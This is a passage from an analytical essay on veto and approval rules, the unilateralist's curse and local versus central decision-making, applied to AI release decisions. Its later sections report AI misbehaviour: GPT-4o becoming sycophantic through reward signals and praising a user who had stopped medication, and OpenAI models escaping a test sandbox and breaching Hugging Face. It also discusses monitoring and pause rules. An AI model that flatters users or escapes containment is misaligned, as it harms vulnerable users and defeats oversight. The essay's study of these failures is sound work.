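In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compared two ways of choosing projects. In what they called a polyarchy, any of several people can approve a project alone, while in a hierarchy every level must approve it. They thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible than those that favour hierarchies, even when everyone sets their approval standards rationally.

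Sah and Stiglitz's conclusion about business projects does not support local decisions in general, because a polyarchy decentralises only the authority to go ahead. Giving every operator a veto decentralises the authority to stop. The organisation then behaves like their hierarchy, because a project needs everyone's consent. Someone could therefore accept their conclusion and still want many people to be able to stop a launch.

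The five-reviewer example shows why the two cases differ. If 1 project in 20 is bad, letting any one reviewer launch a project is better than letting any one reviewer stop it, as long as launching a bad project does less than about 12 times as much harm as missing a good one. Many ordinary investments probably meet that condition, since the investor can lose only the money put in, but a crewed launch doesn't.

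A committee allows something in between. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, weighing the two errors against the cost of evaluating each project. Replacing a single veto with a two-person rule or a majority vote likewise changes how many people must agree.

### When all five reviewers share a mistake

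The figure of 1 in 3,000 depends heavily on the reviewers making independent mistakes. Suppose that, for 10% of unsafe launches, all five share a mistaken belief that leads them to approve. To keep each reviewer's overall error rate at 0.2, their error rate in the remaining cases must be 1/9, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that an unsafe launch passes all five is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.10002.

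Each reviewer is as accurate as before, but unsafe launches now go ahead about 300 times as often. Adding reviewers who share the belief hardly helps. With ten reviewers instead of five, about 10% of unsafe launches would still go ahead, and the share of safe launches stopped would rise from 41% to 65%.

Replacing one of the five with an outsider works much better. If the outsider also misses 20% of unsafe launches but doesn't share the others' belief, the chance of an unsafe launch falls from 10% to about 2%. This supports the Columbia board's proposal for an independent technical authority, even if its staff are no cleverer than the engineers they check. But an outsider who gets all their information from the project's engineers may pick up their mistaken belief.

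NASA had a similar weakness long before Challenger. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, for a few years from 1963 the agency's only safety programme was a "loose federation" of contractors and project offices that checked their own work. It had several sets of reviewers, but they all belonged to the projects they reviewed.

Pieces of equipment can fail together from a single cause. Each of the shuttle's booster joints had two O-rings, but the same cold night stiffened both. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, describes a theorem that a system can be completely reliable even if its parts are not, if it has enough of them. He thought this was little use to organisations because "enough" means an infinite number, at infinite cost. Shared mistakes are a further problem because they limit what even an infinite number of reviewers could achieve.

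Redundancy may not be the best place to start. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* ranks it among the least effective and most costly ways to make a design safe, and favours removing hazards, reducing needless complexity and decoupling parts. For Challenger, a booster joint that worked in the cold would have been a better safeguard than any number of people monitoring the temperature.

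### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several people can start something, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many harmful actions even if everyone wants only the common good. They call this problem the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

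In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile, but with four people there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them does. The group acts too often even though nobody is biased, because only the highest estimate counts, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high.

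People should be more cautious about acting when others have the same power. Someone who alone is willing to act should suspect that they have overestimated the benefits. Under one set of assumptions, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, but two people should each require at least 0.54, and four people at least 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this calculation. They also suggest sharing information, following existing rules or taking a majority vote. Majority voting came close to the best possible result in their simulations with five people.

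The curse also applies to vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any member of a group can spoil an action, the most pessimistic person decides, and the group does too little. Their examples include the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. In the launch example, the same effect produces both the 67% of unsafe launches that go ahead under one rule and the 41% of safe launches that reviewers stop under the other. Anyone who wants to give many people the power to stop an action therefore has to argue that needless stops do much less harm than disasters, not just that more vetoes make better decisions.

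Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that earlier generations may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, cites their admission in arguing against them.

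This disagreement matters more for disclosures than for launches. Leaking a document is irreversible, but its purpose may be to stop something worse. An organisation that forbids anyone to act without the group's agreement will also silence a person like Boisjoly when the group has become used to a danger. It would be safer to forbid anyone to start the hazardous operation alone, but let anyone raise the alarm.

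### Two sites that affect each other

Adapting work is not a yes-or-no decision, so it needs a different model. Imagine two neighbouring units in a chemical plant, each with a setting to choose. Conditions vary at each site, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the settings that would suit each one on its own. They are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The sites' actual settings are *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the total loss is

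(*a*₁ − *t*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *t*₂)² + *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)².

The first two terms measure how badly each setting fits local conditions, and the last measures the harm when the two settings don't match. The number *k* represents how tightly the sites are coupled. If *k* is 0, the best setting at one site doesn't depend on the setting at the other.

A centre that can't see local conditions does best by setting both sites to 0, and loses 2 on average. If each site follows its own conditions fully, both settings fit perfectly but clash with each other, and the average loss is 2*k*. Each site can instead move a fraction *f* of the way towards its ideal setting, for an average loss of 2(1 − *f*)² + 2*kf*², which is lowest when *f* = 1/(1 + *k*). A fully informed centre can do better still, because it can use both sites' conditions to choose each setting.

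| Who chooses the settings | Average loss | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A centre that cannot see local conditions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sites that follow local conditions fully | 2*k* | 1 | 4 |
| Sites that follow them by the fraction 1/(1 + *k*) | 2*k*/(1 + *k*) | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| A fully informed centre | 2*k*/(1 + 2*k*) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The sites do better ignoring each other than obeying a blind centre when coupling is loose (*k* = 0.5), but ignoring each other is twice as bad as obeying it when coupling is tight (*k* = 2). Perrow's dilemma was a choice between these two extremes, ignoring each other and obeying the centre. Sites that restrain themselves by the right amount do better than a blind centre at any *k*, though the advantage is very small when coupling is extremely tight. This fits Weick's idea that the centre should set the premises and leave the decisions to individuals.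 The centre could work out how strongly the sites affect each other and tell each one how far to adapt, without knowing the conditions at either.

The sites do need the right value of *k*. Suppose they think it is 0.5 when it is really 2. They then move two-thirds of the way towards their ideal settings instead of one-third, and lose 2, as much as under a blind centre. People at Zeebrugge made a similar mistake when they adapted their own work without knowing how much others had already reduced the ferry's safety margin.

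The informed centre is most useful when both sites need to make the same large change and neither knows that the other does too. Let *k* = 2 and let each site's ideal setting be either 1 or −1, with equal chance. If both are 1, the informed centre sets both sites to 1 and loses nothing. On their own, the sites would each move only a third of the way, to limit the risk of a clash, and lose 0.89. If the ideal settings are 1 and −1, the centre loses 1.6 and the sites lose 1.78, so the centre has a much smaller advantage.

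### How good do the reports have to be?

In this model, a fully informed centre always does better than the sites deciding on their own. The case for local choice therefore depends on how much information people can't or don't pass on to the centre, and whether that loss is enough to cancel the centre's advantage.

Suppose the centre's reports miss a share *S* of the variance in local conditions. Its average loss is then 2*S* + (1 − *S*) × 2*k*/(1 + 2*k*), which is lower than that of self-restrained sites only if *S* is below *k*²/(1 + *k*)². This limit is 11% for *k* = 0.5 and 44% for *k* = 2, so the centre needs nearly perfect reports to justify taking over when sites hardly affect each other, but fairly poor reports are enough when they affect each other strongly. Better reporting can therefore move the boundary between local and central decisions, as the software that detected nurses'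 worries might have done if the hospitals had used it to make decisions centrally.

Information may get lost because nobody can put it into words in time, or because people have reasons to distort it. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies distortion. Its model has the same kind of loss, but each site has a manager who cares more about that site than about the other. Managers can report anything without penalty, and nobody can check. Head office will compromise between the sites, so each manager exaggerates to move the compromise closer to their own ideal.

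Local choice can be better than control by head office even when coordination between sites is extremely important, provided that the managers are not too selfish. As coordination becomes more important, head office pays less attention to local conditions, so managers exaggerate more and their reports become less useful. Managers who make their own decisions, by contrast, listen to each other more and have less reason to exaggerate when a mismatch would harm them both. If they give their own site less than 17/28 (about 61%) of the weight, and the other site the rest, local choice is always better. Head office is better only when the managers are more selfish than that and the sites are also fairly tightly coupled.

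Alonso and colleagues describe this as an updated version of Hayek's argument. Easy communication doesn't remove the need for local decisions if people have reasons to mislead the centre. The advantage of local decisions is modest when managers are only slightly selfish, because local and central control are equally good when managers care about both sites equally. Head office can also learn a lot from exaggerated reports. By their equations, at *k* = 2, it would still learn about 90% of the variation in local conditions even if each manager cared only about their own site. Their model leaves out knowledge that an honest operator cannot describe, or cannot describe quickly enough, which may be a stronger reason for local choice.

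Some companies have made local choice work by encouraging their divisions to cooperate. In 1923, General Motors set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas. The company also paid managers partly according to its overall profits. In the early 1990s, BP's exploration division split itself into almost 50 largely independent units. Their leaders at first concentrated on their own results, so the company created groups where they could share information and made promotion depend partly on helping other units.

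The Baker panel's criticism of BP's decentralised refineries makes the company an awkward example, but the two accounts are compatible because they concern different parts of the company and different goals. BP rewarded exploration managers for helping one another's businesses succeed. At the refineries, it measured costs and production much more closely than the risk of an explosion. Incentives that make managers cooperate to increase profit do not necessarily make them careful about a danger that is poorly measured.

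### Stopping, adapting and going

Many people should each be able to stop an operation if a disaster would be far worse than a delay and stopping is safe. If false alarms are frequent or expensive, it makes sense to require two people to agree to a long halt, while still letting one person call a brief pause.

An organisation also has to decide who can lift a stop. Suppose that any of the five reviewers can stop a launch, but a sixth person, with the same error rates and independent judgement, can overrule them. An unsafe launch then goes ahead about 20% of the time, almost exactly as often as if the sixth person had decided alone, because a veto now only refers the decision to that person. On the night before the Challenger launch, according to Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made*, Allan McDonald refused to sign the document approving it, and his boss signed instead. The crane rules avoid this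 problem by requiring an operator who stopped work over a safety concern to agree before it resumes.

Operators should have a lot of freedom to adapt where their changes affect few other people, and less where the effects spread. Someone who understands how the parts of the system affect one another should set the limits, and revise them when something elsewhere changes. If two sites may need to make the same large change at once, they also need a quick way to tell each other or the centre.

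Several people should have to approve any dangerous action that nobody can undo, including at least one who has no stake in the project and did not help form the team's beliefs about what is safe. The economists' case for letting one person or team go ahead is much stronger when people can easily reverse the action. A software team can usually withdraw a faulty update, but a company can't recall an AI model that outsiders have already copied.

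Requiring five people's approval and giving five people a veto both let any one of them block a decision. Requiring approval is safer when the decision is irreversible, because under a veto silence can pass for consent, as it did in the Challenger teleconference.

### What the models leave out

The error rates were fixed, but in practice they depend on how an organisation treats its reviewers. Suppose the reviewers are afraid of annoying a customer, and each approves 60% of unsafe launches instead of 20%. The chance that an unsafe launch passes all five rises from 0.032% to 7.8%, although the rule is unchanged. Fear also tends to affect everyone in the room at once, so the real figure could be higher. Requiring reviewers to prove that a launch is unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers felt they had to, would have much the same effect.

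Incentives can change the numbers too. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier models of redundancy for taking people's behaviour as given. In his model, people choose how hard to work and may have different goals from the person who appointed them. One of five reviewers might check less carefully because four others are also checking. The drop in care would have to be large to cancel the benefit of extra reviewers, since five independent reviewers would do worse than one who misses 20% of unsafe launches only if each missed more than about 72%. But if all five skip the same difficult test because each assumes that another has done it, their mistakes are no longer independent.

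False alarms cause delays, and they can also lead an organisation to abandon the veto rule. At the invented error rates, five reviewers with vetoes would have stopped about ten of the shuttle's first 24 flights unnecessarily, and NASA would hardly have kept such a rule. Thiokol's engineers had not tried to stop any of those flights on the eve of launch, so real specialists may raise far fewer false alarms than these rates imply. They may also miss more real dangers, because someone who needs stronger evidence before objecting will object less often, whether or not the danger is real.

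Organisations also do not keep the same balance for long. UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes research by the university's Francisco Polidoro on how firms behave after a serious accident. They concentrate on safety at the expense of efficiency and innovation, but this focus fades as other priorities return, and new errors follow. Heimann (2005) similarly describes "cycles of failure" in *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies*. A rule that stops 41% of safe launches might be popular in the year after a disaster and abandoned ten years later. A less strict rule that the organisation will keep could prevent more accidents in the long run.

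The launch model also assumes that not launching is safe. Where stopping can do harm, as at Three Mile Island, letting any one of five people order a stop recreates the unilateralist's curse.

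## What has happened when local judgement met release decisions at AI companies?

Before an AI company releases a model, testers who have spent hours with it may sense that something is wrong, and managers have to decide whether that is enough reason to delay the release. In the best-documented case, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update despite some testers' doubts and withdrew it within days. OpenAI has since delayed other releases, but the clearest example concerned a danger it could measure. In other cases, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed a chatbot without approval, and a team at OpenAI saw early signs of a security failure, but the people leading the response did not know about those signs.

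### How OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update

In early 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The fullest account of its April update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch. For each major update, engineers separately tested many small changes to the training, then combined them into one model and tested that.

During part of training, the model writes answers and the company scores them using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The combined model then went through four kinds of check.

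| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who used it at length | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
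| A/B test | How a small share of real users responded to the new version | They seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them instead of helping them. OpenAI had told its models to avoid it in its published guidelines, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But according to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing, where some of the experts were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

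OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. Complaints about flattery began right away. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for speaking their truth. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

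OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they might have made the model sycophantic. It believed the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The users' ratings had probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This resembles the separate decisions that combined to sink the ferry at Zeebrugge, except that OpenAI did test the combination. Its tests did not detect the fault because they measured other things.

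The A/B test was an especially poor safeguard against this fault because it counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the training had rewarded the model for earning them. A model that had learned to flatter people would therefore do well in both. In the five-reviewer model, adding reviewers hardly helps if they all share a mistaken belief. Here, the training and the A/B test relied on the same mistaken assumption about what users' approval meant, and only the expert testers seem not to have shared it.

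### What did the testers actually say?

The testers' warning sounds vague in OpenAI's report but much more specific in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the sycophancy.

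The two accounts may be compatible, since the testers may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without naming it in their formal test results. If so, OpenAI had much the same problem as a hospital where nurses write their worries in a record that few colleagues read.

If the testers only had a bad feeling, managers didn't know what to look for when they decided whether to launch or wait. The company could have delayed the launch long enough to test for sycophancy if the testers had named it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, so testing was feasible.

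Both accounts may be biased. OpenAI was explaining a public embarrassment, and ignoring a vague warning is easier to excuse than ignoring a clear one. But it had little reason to invent its admission that testers had raised doubts and that it launched anyway. Some of the newspaper's sources spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. They were describing events from months earlier and knew the outcome, so they may have remembered the warning as clearer than it was. They are less likely to have misremembered that there was a Slack channel, which three people described.

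OpenAI's report does not name the people who approved the launch, and Georgetown Law's brief still listed who they were among its open questions in July 2025. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the decision-makers had heard from the testers directly or had seen only a summary.

### How close is the parallel with Challenger?

In both cases, specialists had doubts they could not express in numbers, and managers went ahead because the available numbers looked good. The two decisions differed in other ways.

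| | Challenger, January 1986 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **The warning** | Cold would slow a particular seal | Behaviour "felt" slightly off, or was too flattering, depending on the account |
| **Evidence for going ahead** | 24 safe flights, none as cold | Good test scores and a trial with real users |
| **What the specialists advised** | Do not launch, until their own company overruled them | Doubts; OpenAI does not mention a formal recommendation |
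| **Could anyone undo it?** | No | Yes, in about a day |
| **Harm** | Seven deaths | Spread over many users and hard to count |

By OpenAI's account, the testers had a weaker case than Boisjoly. He could explain how the joint might fail, and nobody had flown a shuttle in such cold weather. OpenAI's mistake was easier to make because its managers had results from people using the actual product, and Thiokol's managers had nothing comparable.

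In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's report, Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest failure was trusting automated tests and A/B results over testers' vibe checks. Vaughan reached a similar conclusion about NASA, that engineers' concerns should have been enough for a "no". But it is hard to judge how much weight such concerns deserve without knowing how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI has not published.

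Testers' unease can justify delaying an update even if most of their warnings are false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag eight faulty ones and 27 good ones, so a flagged update would have about a 23% chance of being faulty. If a short delay would be enough to find the fault, OpenAI should delay every flagged update as long as a bad release does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a delay. That seems a fairly low bar for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

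The strongest argument in OpenAI's favour, as for software teams that release their own changes, is that it could undo the release, and it noticed the problem within three days. However, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100,000 of them had acted on dangerous encouragement that weekend, that would have been about 5,000 people, and restoring the old model would not have undone what they did.

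The rollback restored a version from late March that, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering. The company did not want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding. It therefore undid only the latest update, much as Thiokol's engineers proposed a limit of 53°F because a shuttle had already flown at that temperature and returned.

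The gradual rise in flattery over several updates may have mattered more than the sudden rise that weekend in April, because a gradual rise is harder to notice and users revolted only at the sudden one. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show what the chatbot caused, and the newspaper does not tie them to the version that OpenAI withdrew.

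### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

In its May 2025 report, OpenAI committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model in an early "alpha" phase. These commitments didn't give testers a veto, since someone else would still decide whether their impressions were serious enough to stop a launch.

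OpenAI has kept the promise to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August with its next major model, gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are the company's own figures, but psychiatrists at Stanford University who worked with the non-profit Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added further tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

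New tests make it easier to catch a known fault, but they don't show whether the company will act on a staff member's impression when no test supports it. The relevant evidence is what happened when staff had doubts about later products.

One case concerned a harmless verbal quirk. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked colleagues to add those words to the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time. It rose further in later models. Staff traced the increase to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

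By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. The problem was too minor for anyone to expect OpenAI to block a launch over it. The episode suggests that a researcher's casual observation could lead to a proper measurement, which the testers' unease had not done in April 2025. But colleagues judged the first increase acceptable and the next models inherited the behaviour, so a harmful behaviour might have spread in the same way.

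Competition also kept up the pressure on releases. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, and GPT-5.2 followed soon after. Some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, according to Aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. An OpenAI executive told Fortune (2025) that the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week, and that "alpha customers" had helped to test the model, which roughly fits the promise of an alpha phase. The employees' request is not a clear test of the main promise, because they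 reportedly wanted a better model, not necessarily a safer one.

OpenAI's plan for an erotic "adult mode", which Altman announced in October 2025, is a stronger case. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. People's judgements about social harm clearly influenced the decision, but investors and advisers objected as well as staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, and that the software for checking users' ages mistook about 12% of minors for adults. It isn't possible to tell whether the employees' objections alone would have been enough.

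OpenAI also delayed a major model, Astra, in the summer of 2026, at first because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead, as Boisjoly thought it should be. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then reported that benchmarks and expert assessments had confirmed the danger, and that OpenAI had spent several weeks strengthening its safeguards before deciding that the model was safe enough to release.

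But OpenAI had already defined hacking ability as a danger and had a written threshold and tests for it, whereas sycophancy had no such threshold in April 2025. Testers' impressions are most useful for dangers that nobody has listed yet, and the Astra delay doesn't show how OpenAI would treat such a danger.

In none of these episodes did OpenAI hold back a release because testers felt uneasy even though the measurements looked good. The company may still have kept its word, because an update that it quietly fixed or abandoned would leave little public trace. The GPT-4o decision became public only because the update went badly, and outsiders don't hear about updates where testers had doubts and managers were right to ignore them. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how often its testers object, how often their objections delay a launch, and how the updates it releases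 over their objections turn out.

### Grok and the power to change a model alone

While employees close to the model had too little influence over the GPT-4o release, an employee at xAI had too much influence over its chatbot Grok, by the company's account. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X. Reuters' *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised change that bypassed its normal review process. According to IT-Online, the change instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, which xAI said broke its internal policies.

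According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for problems that automated systems had missed. Engadget notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

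Changes to a system prompt are easy to make and take effect almost immediately. This is useful in an emergency, as when OpenAI edited the prompt on the Sunday night to reduce ChatGPT's flattery. But one person can also alter what a chatbot tells a very large audience before anyone else has reviewed the change. This is a simple case of the unilateralist's curse, in which the person most willing to act decides for everyone. Requiring a second person to approve each change would prevent most such cases with little extra work, and software teams that rely on peer review already do this. An emergency exception could let one person restore an earlier prompt but not write a new one.

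The Grok case provides little evidence about local knowledge, because nothing suggests that the person who made the change had noticed a danger or was trying to prevent one. xAI itself called the change "unauthorised", which suited the company because it put the blame on an individual instead of on company policy. xAI did not disclose who made the change, and if it was a senior person, the case is not an example of junior staff having too much freedom.

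The new rules could not prevent every failure. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* says this followed a system update and a push to make the chatbot "less politically correct". That sounds more like the company's decision than one employee's, and a rule against unauthorised changes cannot stop a bad change that managers want.

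### Who could stop the work before the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during internal tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was a research-only model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a pre-release review, however strict, would have come too late or not at all.

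OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an account of what its own staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw early signs that a model was getting round its restrictions |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opened an incident and began repairs |
| About 8 July | Staff resumed the tests on the repaired system |
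| 19 July | A security alert led staff to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the activity to the breach at Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

The people leading the response on 5 July did not know how significant the other team's observations in May were. OpenAI does not suggest that anyone hid them, so this looks like what Vaughan called structural secrecy. As before the Challenger disaster, people close to the work had noticed something first, but OpenAI does not say in its account whether they thought it was dangerous or tried to raise an alarm.

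The decision to resume the tests seems to have mattered most. The security team interrupted the tests, but it treated the problem as a fault in one service and let them continue once it had repaired that service. If restarting had required the agreement of someone who knew about the signs in May, that person might have recognised that the repair was not enough. The crane rules similarly require the operator who stopped a lift to agree before it resumes.

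OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its announcement does not specify who will have that authority, but it does include a rule for the most severe alerts from the software that monitors its models. The researchers and security engineers on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

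This rule addresses what went wrong on the eve of the Challenger launch, because the responders don't have to prove that the activity is dangerous. If they are still unsure after half an hour, the work stops. The rule is easier to adopt for a test than for a shuttle launch or a hospital treatment, because pausing a test usually wastes only time and computing power. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases automatically. That would be even faster, but it would remove people from the decision and make the shutdown depend on whether the monitor detected the danger.

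OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. At the time of the incident, monitors covered much of OpenAI's other internal work but not these tests.

This time OpenAI did stop important work, pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks and holding back its largest planned run until 28 August. But it did so because of a serious breach of another company, not because of the signs its own staff had seen in May.

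This account is more trustworthy than OpenAI's report on GPT-4o in one respect, because outsiders examined the events. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the models' behaviour. Outside pressure may have helped. A few days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised to publish its findings. However, the account of who told whom inside OpenAI still came largely from the company itself.

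### Do staff concerns reach the decisions?

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article in Axios, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that by late 2026 many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

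An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model so that it could improve security.

The article is good evidence that serious disagreement existed, but weaker evidence of how common the fears were, because its sources were anonymous and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. It also doesn't show that executives had overruled anyone. The models were still unreleased, and Mills's sources said the companies were struggling to make them safe enough to release. This could mean that the employees' concerns were having an effect, or that executives shared them.

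The anonymous reports are more believable because some researchers had spoken under their own names two months earlier. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He thought that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

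Marks's description conflicts with the complaint that executives are out of touch, although each could be true of different people or companies. If he is right, the usual picture of worried engineers and confident managers does not fit these companies well. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon did not think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety, but he feared that even a careful company might take greater risks to avoid falling behind. Moving authority from executives to researchers would not remove that pressure, because researchers also know what their competitors are doing. Thiokol's engineers had likewise taken NASA's schedule for granted. A veto for researchers might still help if they were less willing than executives to give in to the pressure, but these reports give no way to measure that.

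Some people at both companies favoured keeping the most powerful models for internal use. Anthropic was already doing this with at least one model, "Model 2", which it described in August. Its staff used the model heavily for coding and other work, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trained experimental models it did not intend to release, so it was not necessarily responding to anyone's fears.

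Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from some dangers, but as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, it "doesn't make it safe". The company may also never have to decide whether to launch the model, which is when companies have usually asked testers for their doubts. Anyone who notices a problem with such a model would need the power to interrupt its everyday use, and someone with no deadline to meet would have to decide when to resume it.

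## How far do the lessons hold for teams that build AI?

The lessons from Challenger and the other accidents apply only partly to AI teams. People who build AI face some of the same pressures as Thiokol's engineers, which is a reason to put safety limits under the control of someone with no release date to meet. But researchers who make the comparison have little evidence from inside the companies, and AI differs from rockets in ways that affect which decisions should be local. Some of the work is also now done by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and teams of agents fail in their own ways.

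### Are AI companies learning to accept danger?

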